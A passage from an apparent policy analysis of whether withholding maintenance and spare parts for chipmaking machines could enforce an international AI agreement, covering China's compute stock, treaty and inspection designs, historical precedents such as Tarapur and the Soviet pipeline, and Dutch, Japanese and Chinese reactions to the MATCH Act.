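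A cut-off might do more damage at memory fabs. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to an expected 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Memory wafers also need immersion scanners. If each wafer took 40 exposures, which is only a guess, 30,000 wafers a month would occupy 12 scanners working at half their maximum rate, and 100,000 would occupy 40. Memory could easily need more scanners than Huawei's logic dies, but the total would still be a small part of the fleet.

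The planned expansion is more vulnerable than the scanner count suggests, because CXMT still needs most of the equipment installed. If suppliers refused to install it, they wouldn't reduce China's current memory production, but they could prevent much of the growth that Huawei is counting on.

### The chips a country already has

Withholding service reduces only the number of chips a country makes in future. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's existing supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip first shipped in 2022. About 1 million of the total is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. Foreign governments could cut off that access much faster than they could reduce a fab's output by withholding service.

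The other 1.8 million or so are in China. Chinese companies designed about half of them, and the rest came from abroad, legally or through smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will add about 880,000. At that rate, China needs about two years to make as much computing power as it already has at home. If a cut-off stopped all production on its first day, then compared with no cut-off, China would have a third less computing power after one year and half as much after two. A real cut-off would take longer to have this effect.

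Countries supplied by TSMC would notice a halt sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's existing supply, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million. A year without new chips could leave these countries with less than half the computing power they had expected.

Importing chips could undo the effect of withholding service. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, so a government that withheld service but allowed sales on that scale would achieve very little.

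A country's existing chips would also stay useful for longer under an agreement than under export controls. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, China's 1.8 million chips would fall from 9 per cent of it to about 1.5 per cent in two years. Export controls that aim to keep China behind would then be succeeding. An agreement that limited everyone would also hold back China's rivals, so a violator's existing chips would lose their value more slowly.

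### What could existing chips train?

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so the time it takes is roughly

days = operations / (chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the training program achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training.

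*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^26 operations in 29 days. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders.

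One existing data centre might be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, all Huawei chips. The site has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 20 per cent utilisation, it could do 10^26 operations in about 72 days. Huawei's chips are hard to train on, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave up an attempt to train a model on them even after Huawei sent engineers to help. But China also has the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s in foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's.

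These chips will eventually fail, and ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't subtract those that already have. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the 1.8 million in China would fall to about 1.1 million after five years. That would still be enough for many training runs of this size.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and guessed that one of them might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. That matters for where an agreement should set its limit. It makes less difference to a cut-off of service, because 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish even that run in about three months.

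### Better algorithms

The same chips can also train better models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Kaplan writes that these improvements have contributed more than anything else to models' recent gains in capability. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says better training methods can produce stronger models with the same computing power or less (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

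The computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Earlier work found that it fell about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing, and finds a 16- to 60-fold annual fall between 2023 and 2025. The threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, while MIRI's includes later stages.

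Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with the decline of a fab. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for a month today. After two years, the same result would take about 11,000 chips at the threefold rate, 2,800 at the sixfold rate and 400 at the sixteenfold rate. A country that made no new chips could therefore still train better models each year, as long as it had access to the improved methods.

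A shortage of chips would slow the search for those methods, though, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a cut-off halved a country's research computing but left its labour unchanged, progress would continue at 73 per cent of its former speed, so two years' worth of progress would take about two years and nine months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also assume that spending on computing drives better algorithms, and their model rules out runaway progress from software alone. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

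This slowdown would be worst for a country that had to discover everything itself. A country that could read others' research would lose less, because using a method takes far less computing than finding it. *The Closing Window* therefore includes limits on AI research in its plan for restraining AI, and it rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Withholding service from fabs can't impose limits on research.

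### Which violations could a cut-off stop in time?

The answer depends mainly on whether the violator needs chips that don't exist yet.

| Violation | Time the violator needs | Likely effect of withholding service |
|---|---|---|
| Running a forbidden model it already has | Almost none | None |
| Training a forbidden model on existing chips | Roughly one to three months | None |
| Switching a working fab to AI chips | About five months to the first finished chips | Usually too slow |
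| Accumulating chips from existing fabs | A year or more | Some reduction in later years |
| Adding logic or memory capacity | A year or more | Could delay it substantially |

The first two violations are the most urgent, and withholding service would be useless against both. *The Closing Window* says that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that a state has deleted every copy. Stopping these violations would require control over the chips or the data centres that house them.

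Switching a working fab from phone chips to AI chips is slower. The five months in the table is the time Epoch AI allows between starting a wafer of high-bandwidth memory and finishing the AI chip. But a parts embargo could easily take longer than that to reduce output, and a state could protect the few scanners it needed. A working remote shutdown would be fast enough if the fab had left its machines connected.

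Governments have more time to act because chips take time to accumulate, but production could continue long after a cut-off begins. If a cut-off took a year to reduce output, Huawei could make another 880,000 H100-equivalents during that year at its 2026 rate, enough for nearly 11 data centres the size of Horinger.

Withholding service works best against expansion. If CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory grows from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, equipment added after 2026 will provide 70 per cent of its 2028 capacity. Vendors could refuse to install their share of that equipment. Chinese toolmakers would supply some of the missing machines, as they did for YMTC, but YMTC's expansion still suffered when its American vendors left.

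## How would servicing fit into an AI agreement?

Researchers have published several detailed plans for verifying an AI agreement, and most would send inspectors into chip fabs to track the machines and materials going in and the chips coming out. The plans barely cover who maintains the machines. Using servicing for verification therefore means combining parts of these plans with lessons from older agreements in which supply depended on inspection.

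### What the published proposals would control

The most detailed plan for tracking chipmaking machines is in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Governments would tell an international organisation where their machines are, and inspectors would check the reports with methods adapted from nuclear treaties. A fab could cheat by under-reporting what its declared machines produce. To detect this, Baker suggests fitting instruments to the machines and monitoring the fab's purchases of materials. A fab could also install undeclared machines, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans and watch the gates for machine components. Finding a secret fab would take satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections at short notice. Baker describes these measures to prove that reliable checks are possible, not to recommend a policy.

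*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors count a fab's lithography machines to work out the most chips it could make. Inspectors could also take part-finished chips off the line to check whether the design follows the rules. Counting machines gives only a loose limit on output. Fifty immersion scanners running nonstop could finish about 1.2 million wafers a year if each wafer needed 100 exposures, so a fab that declared 500,000 could hide up to about 700,000 more. Vendors can read the scanners' exposure counters during servicing, which would give a much tighter limit.

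Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification methods adds cameras, interviews with fab employees, and records of every transfer along the supply chain. It also includes shared export controls, under which an international authority would license shipments of AI chips and major components to listed countries. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to make these controls withstand a country that later decides to break the agreement. Servicing partly addresses this problem, because such a country could lose access to parts it needs for the machines it already has.

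*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would set up a technical body under a council initially made up of the United States and China. Plants that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members could normally trade AI chips with one another, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both council members, who would consider the risk that the recipient would divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

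The draft's definition of equipment lists lithography, etching, deposition, measuring, testing and packaging machines, and leaves a fuller list to an annex. It does not mention spare parts or repairs. The annex would need to address them, because if a laser chamber counted as equipment, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on every replacement. China's roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners could need more than 400 replacements a year if each ran hard enough to need one every ten months.

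Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, come closest to using servicing as a tool. They propose a register of critical items in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Core manufacturing and design hardware | EUV scanners, inspection machines, Zeiss lenses, Cymer lasers, chip-design software |
| Components and consumables | EUV masks, pure gases, photoresists, quartz parts for process chambers |
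| Advanced packaging equipment | Bonding machines, equipment for high-bandwidth memory |

A company or country that broke the rules could lose future access to the items on the register. In a separate passage about tracking finished chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention "denying upstream support from vendors" as another way to pressure violators, but they don't explain how it would work. Their examples leave out immersion scanners, although the lasers and lenses would cover some of their parts.

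Two other proposals would restrict chipmaking itself. *The Closing Window* calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and recommends export controls on equipment to preserve it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, which they think is feasible because of the "cost, size, and fragility" of chip production. They see no technical obstacle to verifying that a fab has shut down, but say that inspections of working fabs would still take significant effort to implement. During such a pause, an idle fab would need maintenance if its owner wanted to restart it quickly, so withholding service would slow a restart and give other governments more warning.

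None of these proposals seems to develop servicing as a tool in its own right. They include loss of supply as a punishment, but not as part of a bargain in which a fab gets dependable service for as long as it passes inspection.

### One possible arrangement

Suppose the main chipmaking countries and the vendors' home governments agree to cap the number of AI chips each country makes. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which international inspectors visit Taiwan even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

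Each government would start by declaring its fabs. One simple rule would cover every site that has an immersion or EUV scanner, whatever it makes, because a rule based on the product would let a fab avoid declaration by claiming to make phone chips. Governments would also declare advanced packaging plants, since AI chips are easiest to recognise there. Each declaration would include the building's layout and planned output. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to register their large clusters of AI chips and requires updates at least every 90 days, and the same timetable could work for fabs.

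The next step is a register of machines and parts. The fab would list the serial number and location of every scanner, and the vendor would separately list every scanner it had delivered. Inspectors would start by investigating any differences between the two lists. The register should include only a few kinds of parts, such as laser chambers, wafer stages and projection lenses, because tracking every seal and chamber ring would be too much work. Tracking several hundred laser chambers a year should be manageable. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checked 25,000 tamper-evident seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

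Retired scanners would have to stay on the register, because a fab could strip them for parts. The draft treaty counts a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and it bans unauthorised salvage. A complete ban on salvage would be wasteful for scanners, so the fab could instead report which part it had moved to which machine.

Service would then depend on inspection. A fab that passed would receive a certificate valid for, say, six months. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments would write their export licences so that vendors could send parts and engineers to any certified fab without further approval. If the inspectors came late, the certificate would renew automatically, because otherwise a government could cut off a fab by delaying the inspection.

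It would be harder to settle how many spare parts the fab may stock. For a fab that changes laser chambers 60 times a year, a three-month stock covers 15 changes. A small stock makes the threat of suspension more serious, but a late shipment or a hostile foreign government could then harm a fab that had done nothing wrong. One compromise is to keep a larger reserve inside the country, in a warehouse sealed by the technical body. The host government could break in and take the parts, but everyone would know. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly recommends that controls built into AI chips should make tampering evident but need not make it impossible. The reserve would still weaken the threat of suspension, because a government that had decided to leave the agreement would seize the parts.

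Someone also has to decide whether a fab has broken the rules. The vendor shouldn't, because it earns money from the fab, and neither should its home government, which may be the fab's rival. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions, so China could protect SMIC from punishment and the United States could protect Intel.

A panel could avoid this. The United States and China might each appoint three members and jointly choose three more from other countries. Finding a breach would require six of the nine votes, so if the accused country's appointees all voted against it, all three jointly chosen members would have to vote for it. The suspension would then take effect unless both governments agreed to stop it.

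The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a comparable rule. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that governments can still refuse to carry out a decision they were unable to block.

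The penalties would become more severe if the fab or its government refused to put things right:

| Stage | What leads to it | What stops | What continues | How to return to full service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The data don't match the declaration | Nothing | All service | Give an explanation that inspectors can confirm |
| Limited suspension | The panel finds a breach, or the fab refuses an inspection | New machines and upgrades for that fab | Repairs and spare parts | Correct the breach and pass a full inspection |
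| Parts suspension | The fab has not corrected the breach after 60 days | Repairs and spare parts too | Urgent safety work; visits to read the counters | Correct the breach and pass two inspections |
| National suspension | The government protects the fab or has hidden another | New machines, repairs and parts for all the country's declared fabs | Urgent safety work; visits to read the counters | Make a new declaration and admit inspectors to every site on it |

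Visits to read the counters continue throughout the suspension, because a complete withdrawal would leave the other governments with less information when they most needed it. The fab might refuse to admit engineers who came only to monitor it, and inspectors would then have to read the counters. Once the fab had met the conditions in the last column, service would resume within a fixed number of days, without a new vote. A fab that expected the suspension to continue whatever it did would have no reason to cooperate.

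### A suspected violation

A hypothetical fab with 50 immersion scanners declares 40,000 finished wafers a month, of which 5,000 carry AI chips, the most the agreement allows. Each wafer normally needs 100 immersion exposures, so the scanners should record 4 million a month, but one month they record 4.6 million.

The technical body asks why, and the fab says that it has changed its process and now needs 115 exposures per wafer. At that rate, 40,000 wafers would take 4.6 million exposures, but so would 46,000 wafers at the old rate of 100. The lasers fire about the same number of pulses either way, so the vendor's data on laser wear can't show whether the fab changed its process or made more wafers.

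Inspectors therefore go to the fab, pick 20 batches of wafers at random and compare each batch's exposure records with the layers on the wafers. If the average is 115, the fab updates its declaration and service continues without interruption. This would probably be a common outcome. If 40 fabs reported every month and 2 per cent of reports contained a discrepancy, the body would have about ten queries a year, and stopping service over each one would make the arrangement intolerable.

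Suppose instead that the average is 100. Gate records show about 6,000 more wafers leaving each month than the fab declared, and samples from the packaging plant show that the extra wafers carry AI dies. The fab has made 11,000 AI wafers a month, more than double its allowance. The panel rules against the fab 50 days after the suspicious data arrived, and the fab loses access to new machines and upgrades.

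By then the fab has been overproducing for about 80 days, including the month that raised the alarm, and has made 16,000 extra wafers. If each wafer holds 60 large dies and 30 per cent of them work, that makes about 288,000 excess working dies. Suspending service doesn't affect dies already made, but some will still be waiting for packaging, so the inspectors' most urgent job is to find and seal those. To regain full service, the fab would have to hand over or destroy the excess dies, and accept a smaller allowance if it had already delivered some of them.

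If the government refuses, the fab stops receiving spare parts 60 days after the ruling. A parts embargo works slowly, so other governments would need faster penalties, such as trade sanctions, to stop production soon.

### Approved fabs in China

The United States has already made the supply of chipmaking equipment to China depend on inspection. In 2007 BIS, the US export-control office, started its validated end-user programme. It let American companies ship specified goods to approved customers in China without a licence for each order. The customers had to use the goods for civilian purposes, keep records and admit US officials for on-site reviews. SMIC was among the first five companies BIS approved.

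The reviews needed the Chinese government's cooperation. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, warned that BIS had approved companies before agreeing with China on how the visits would work. The two governments settled the procedures early the next year. The parties to an AI agreement should settle such procedures before the first delivery, because a supplier has less to bargain with once the machines have arrived.

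The programme became much more important after the October 2022 controls, which threatened the supply of American equipment and parts to South Korean companies' memory fabs in China. BIS first gave Samsung and SK Hynix temporary permission to keep importing what they needed, and in October 2023 it gave their Chinese fabs open-ended approval under the programme. TSMC's fab in Nanjing received similar approval in 2024.

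In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the South Korean companies' approvals at the end of the year, and it withdrew TSMC's too. BIS called the approvals a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it did not accuse the chipmakers of breaking the conditions. It said it would license what the fabs needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade, and it later issued annual licences for 2026.

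The programme shows that officials can make deliveries conditional on inspection without approving each shipment, and that China has accepted such inspections. It also shows that a supplier can easily end the bargain. Samsung and SK Hynix lost their open-ended approval, and with it the prospect of expanding, although BIS alleged no breach. Under the arrangement above, the vendors' governments could withdraw approval only after a refused inspection or a panel ruling, so they would have to give up the right to do so for other reasons, including commercial ones.

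The reviews also had a narrower purpose than verifying an AI agreement. American officials wanted to know whether approved customers were using the goods as promised and had not diverted them to the military. They were not trying to measure how many AI chips a fab made.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India provides a longer test of conditional supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur. India agreed to run them on American fuel and accepted international inspection of the site. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had helped build.

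Congress responded in 1978 by barring nuclear exports to most countries unless they admitted inspectors to all their nuclear facilities. India refused, although it continued to admit inspectors to Tarapur. In 1980 the US nuclear regulator rejected further fuel shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate supported him by 48 votes to 46, but the dispute continued. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

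France supplied the fuel until the original agreement expired in 1993. By then France also required inspection of all India's facilities, a stricter rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, had adopted in 1992. China, which had not yet joined the group, supplied the next fuel in the mid-1990s. Russia was a member but supplied fuel in 2001 and again in 2006 under an exception for safety, over American objections.

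The threat to cut off fuel never persuaded India to open all its facilities to inspection. Inspections of Tarapur itself continued because the new suppliers also insisted on them. Inspections can therefore continue after a change of supplier, as long as the new one demands the same access.

An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems. It could set the conditions at the start, whereas the United States imposed a much broader condition 15 years after its promise to India. It could also require every government with an important vendor to follow the panel's decisions. The exception for urgent safety work would need to be limited to jobs such as repairing a toxic gas leak, so that nobody could use it to deliver a new laser.

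Replacing the supplier would be harder for some machines than it was for uranium at Tarapur. EUV scanners have no alternative supplier. Immersion scanners are closer to the Tarapur case, and etching machines are closer still. China could also eventually become its own supplier, and rules binding foreign vendors would not prevent that.

### Inspectors, cameras and engineers

An agreement wouldn't need to rely on vendors' engineers just to save money on inspectors. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. Barnett and colleagues say that a few dozen advanced fabs make most of the chips that matter for AI. Visiting 50 fabs every week would take 2,600 inspections a year, which is a realistic number, though the inspectors would need different skills from the IAEA's.

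Engineers are more useful for getting inside the machines. Baker warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly could be technically harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips, and raise greater worries about secrets. But a vendor's engineer already opens the machine for repairs, with the fab's consent. An inspector could attend a scheduled repair, photograph the old part's serial number and watch the engineer read the counter. This would add little downtime. The engineer could also tell the inspector whether the counter looked genuine, which a ceiling camera can't do.

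Servicing also exists now, unlike some of the technology in other proposals. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into AI chips to count their calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Governments could write inspection conditions into service licences much sooner. But servicing concerns how many chips a fab makes, whereas the meters would show how people use them.

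Service engineers can't replace inspectors, because inspectors need the right to enter rooms where nothing is broken and to take away samples. Cameras and gate checks also work between repairs and don't depend on a company that wants to keep its customer. If a dispute stopped all servicing, inspectors would still have a legal right to enter the site.

The history of nuclear inspection suggests that undeclared fabs might be a bigger problem than declared ones. Baker found no case in which a country had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard inspections. The serious failures came at undeclared sites. The IAEA investigated secret facilities in four countries, and in three of them it learned about the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

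A servicing arrangement has the same weakness, since vendors see only the machines they service. The agreement would therefore also need a right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice and a way for intelligence agencies to pass on tips.

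## Would the states involved accept such an arrangement?

No government seems to have publicly proposed making the servicing of fabs part of an AI agreement. The closest evidence is how governments have reacted to the MATCH Act, a pending US bill that would restrict allied vendors' servicing of Chinese fabs. This evidence is imperfect because a government that rejects an order from the US might still comply with a treaty it helped write.

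### The Netherlands

In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry called the reach of a US bill, the MATCH Act, over Dutch companies "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government already controls exports of chipmaking machines, but it objects to another country deciding how it should do so.

The Dutch government's reasons appear in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions answered in writing by the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma. He says that each country is responsible for its own export-control law, and that the Netherlands shares its allies' security concerns but judges each application on its merits, under European rules that don't single out countries. He says the bill would by default refuse every application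 for China and a few other countries. The questioner also asked whether a ban on servicing machines already sold would force ASML to break its contracts, but Sjoerdsma did not answer directly.

His tone hardened over the year. In June he told reporters in Washington that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable (Euronext, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). In November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell). He also complained that the United States was still selling China very powerful AI chips while demanding more restrictions from its allies, according to Huxiu.

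ASML's sales in China also matter. They came to €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29.1 per cent of the company's total, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. (The more familiar figure of 33 per cent probably counts only machines.) Servicing is a small part of this. IO+ says estimates usually put ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which would be about 3 or 4 per cent of the company's total sales if the figure is annual. ASML could therefore bear a suspension of service at one Chinese fab fairly easily. An agreement's penalties would be expensive for ASML only if they stopped it from selling new machines anywhere in China.

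Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that the Dutch government plans to work with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the measure out of the US defence bill. If that fails, the government will ask the US administration not to enforce the law, and will look at how the Netherlands and the European Union could respond. Sjoerdsma has not said what that response might be.

The second plan looks weak. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws. It applied the statute to American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but companies such as Total and Maersk left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would be in a similar position, since it needs American light sources and has large American customers.

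An agreement could satisfy the main Dutch objection if the Netherlands helped write it. But under the arrangement outlined in the previous section, the United States and China would choose the entire panel. The Dutch government won't let the United States set its licensing policy, so it is unlikely to let the United States and China set it together. The Netherlands and Japan would probably want seats on the panel, even though their vendors have money at stake in its decisions.

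### The European Commission and Japan

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers that day. Germany also has ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf to protect. France's trade minister said that all the EU's instruments remained available, but that his government would not "react impulsively", Chen reports.

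Šefčovič also said that Europe's existing controls were effective and that there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). This can be true only in the sense that exporters obey the rules. SMIC makes AI chips on scanners that ASML sold legally, and supporters of the MATCH Act regard that as the problem.

Japan's government does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill, although IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies the bill could affect. Japan is already under pressure from China in a dispute over Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned certain exports to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). In September China began requiring importers to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane,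 a gas that fabs use to form thin films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China called this a provisional anti-dumping measure and that Japan protested.

Japan might reasonably fear worse retaliation if it told Tokyo Electron to stop servicing a Chinese fab. It would be safer giving that order under a treaty that China had signed, especially one that forbade retaliation against a country for carrying out the panel's decisions. China could still find an unrelated reason to punish a Japanese exporter, and the dichlorosilane case shows how hard it might be to prove that the punishment was retaliation.

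### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States has tried before to stop European companies from supplying a rival. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

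European governments told their companies to carry on. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver compressors it had already built. The United States punished several of the companies by denying them American goods and technology, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. The Europeans were particularly annoyed that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union, and Sjoerdsma's complaint about AI chips is much the same.

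ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might end differently. Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, so the bill is no surprise. Both countries have tacitly let the United States use its rules on foreign-made goods against smugglers. European leaders thought the pipeline was vital to their energy security, whereas losing Chinese customers mainly hurts particular companies. The allies have also tolerated worse from the United States, including threats to annex Greenland.

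Sjoerdsma would dispute the point about security. He said in June that the bill might give the United States control over "decisions that affect our national security". But the United States has more leverage than it had in 1982, when a French company could make the pipeline turbines' most important part under an existing licence. ASML could not quickly replace the light sources it gets from California.

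Washington might therefore win this time, at least for a few years. That would be enough for a policy of denial, which only requires vendors to withhold service, but an agreement would require them to keep honest records, report as promised and resume service once a fab had corrected a breach. A government that had joined under threat could meet these obligations slowly and grudgingly without openly refusing.

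### What would China want?

China's foreign ministry called American chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in response to a US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) applies the same argument to the MATCH Act, which proposes limits on servicing.

China's legal response is more concrete. In April 2026 it issued regulations that let it take countermeasures against foreign laws whose application abroad it considers unlawful. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that China had announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out such laws, and that its countermeasures could also apply abroad. IO+ reports that foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts in order to comply with foreign sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed,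 ASML might have to choose between breaking American law and breaking Chinese law.

An agreement would have to remove this conflict. A vendor that suspended service to SMIC on the panel's orders would also be breaking a contract, and would need protection from Chinese courts and officials. China could write an exemption into its law before the agreement took effect. Whether it was willing to do so would help show early on if it meant to accept the penalties.

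China's best-known means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets such as those normally found in the motors that move a scanner's wafer stages. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on rare earths, including extra scrutiny of exports for making advanced chips, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States. Before the truce, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had suggested responding with tighter controls on ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*.

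The Netherlands has also faced this kind of pressure. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks. Dutch ministers would have this episode in mind when deciding whether to cut off parts and servicing to a Chinese fab.

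China is trying to end its dependence on foreign equipment. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Zhang quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, who expects Chinese lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

China probably wouldn't sign an agreement that required its fabs to stay dependent on its rivals. But its fabs already depend on foreign vendors, and nothing now protects them from a cut-off. An agreement could at least specify when service may stop and what would restore it. That would have some value to SMIC, although China would remember that Samsung and SK Hynix lost their American approvals without being accused of a breach.

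A limit on the other side's chips would be worth much more. The American Enterprise Institute report puts China's capacity at only 1 to 2 per cent of that of the US-led chip industry. Epoch AI estimates 2026 output at about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. If an agreement capped each side at 5 million a year, Nvidia's output would fall by 78 per cent, while Huawei's could grow more than fivefold. If each side instead had to halve its output, Nvidia would keep its lead of 26 to 1. China would have good reason to accept the first deal and reject the second, whatever the servicing terms. The United States would probably prefer the second.

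China would also insist on the right to develop its own machines. If it got that right, foreign vendors would gradually lose both their leverage and their ability to observe production. Even if Chinese toolmakers reported the same data as ASML, few governments would expect Beijing to order them to stop repairing SMIC's scanners. Conditional servicing would be more realistic as a temporary measure, useful while inspectors gain experience and other ways of checking become available.

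### Who would cut off TSMC?

Most of the world's AI chips come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, use memory made largely in South Korea and go to American companies. An agreement that let vendors cut off SMIC but not TSMC would look to China like an export control that also required inspections.

ASML could probably halt production at TSMC, and faster than at SMIC, because no one else can supply or maintain EUV scanners, but it would be difficult to find a government willing to order this. Customers outside China should provide about 80 per cent of ASML's sales in 2026, and the makers of AI chips and their memory are among the largest. The Dutch government would therefore risk far more of ASML's income than it would by cutting off China.

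If the accused fab were in Arizona, the Dutch government might call for another review of the evidence before stopping ASML from servicing it. Withdrawing service would mean confronting the country that guarantees Dutch defence, and the United States could respond by stopping deliveries of light sources to ASML. Japan also depends on American protection, and Washington would be very unlikely to order Applied Materials to stop servicing a fab that was making chips for Nvidia. European carmakers and phone companies would suffer too if TSMC's production fell.

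Dutch law would at least allow equal treatment, since its licence rules don't single out China. The agreement could make every fab's certificate lapse once the panel found a serious breach, so that no minister would have to decide to punish an ally. But China would know that ministers could still change the rules under American pressure.

China might put more trust in a penalty it could impose itself. The agreement could let China suspend certain rare-earth exports to a country whose fab had broken the limit, after the same ruling and with the same conditions for restoring supply. Each side would then control something the other's industry needed. But rare earths also go into cars, wind turbines and medical scanners, so the harm would spread well beyond the fab. And companies could stockpile them, as Chinese fabs do with spare parts.

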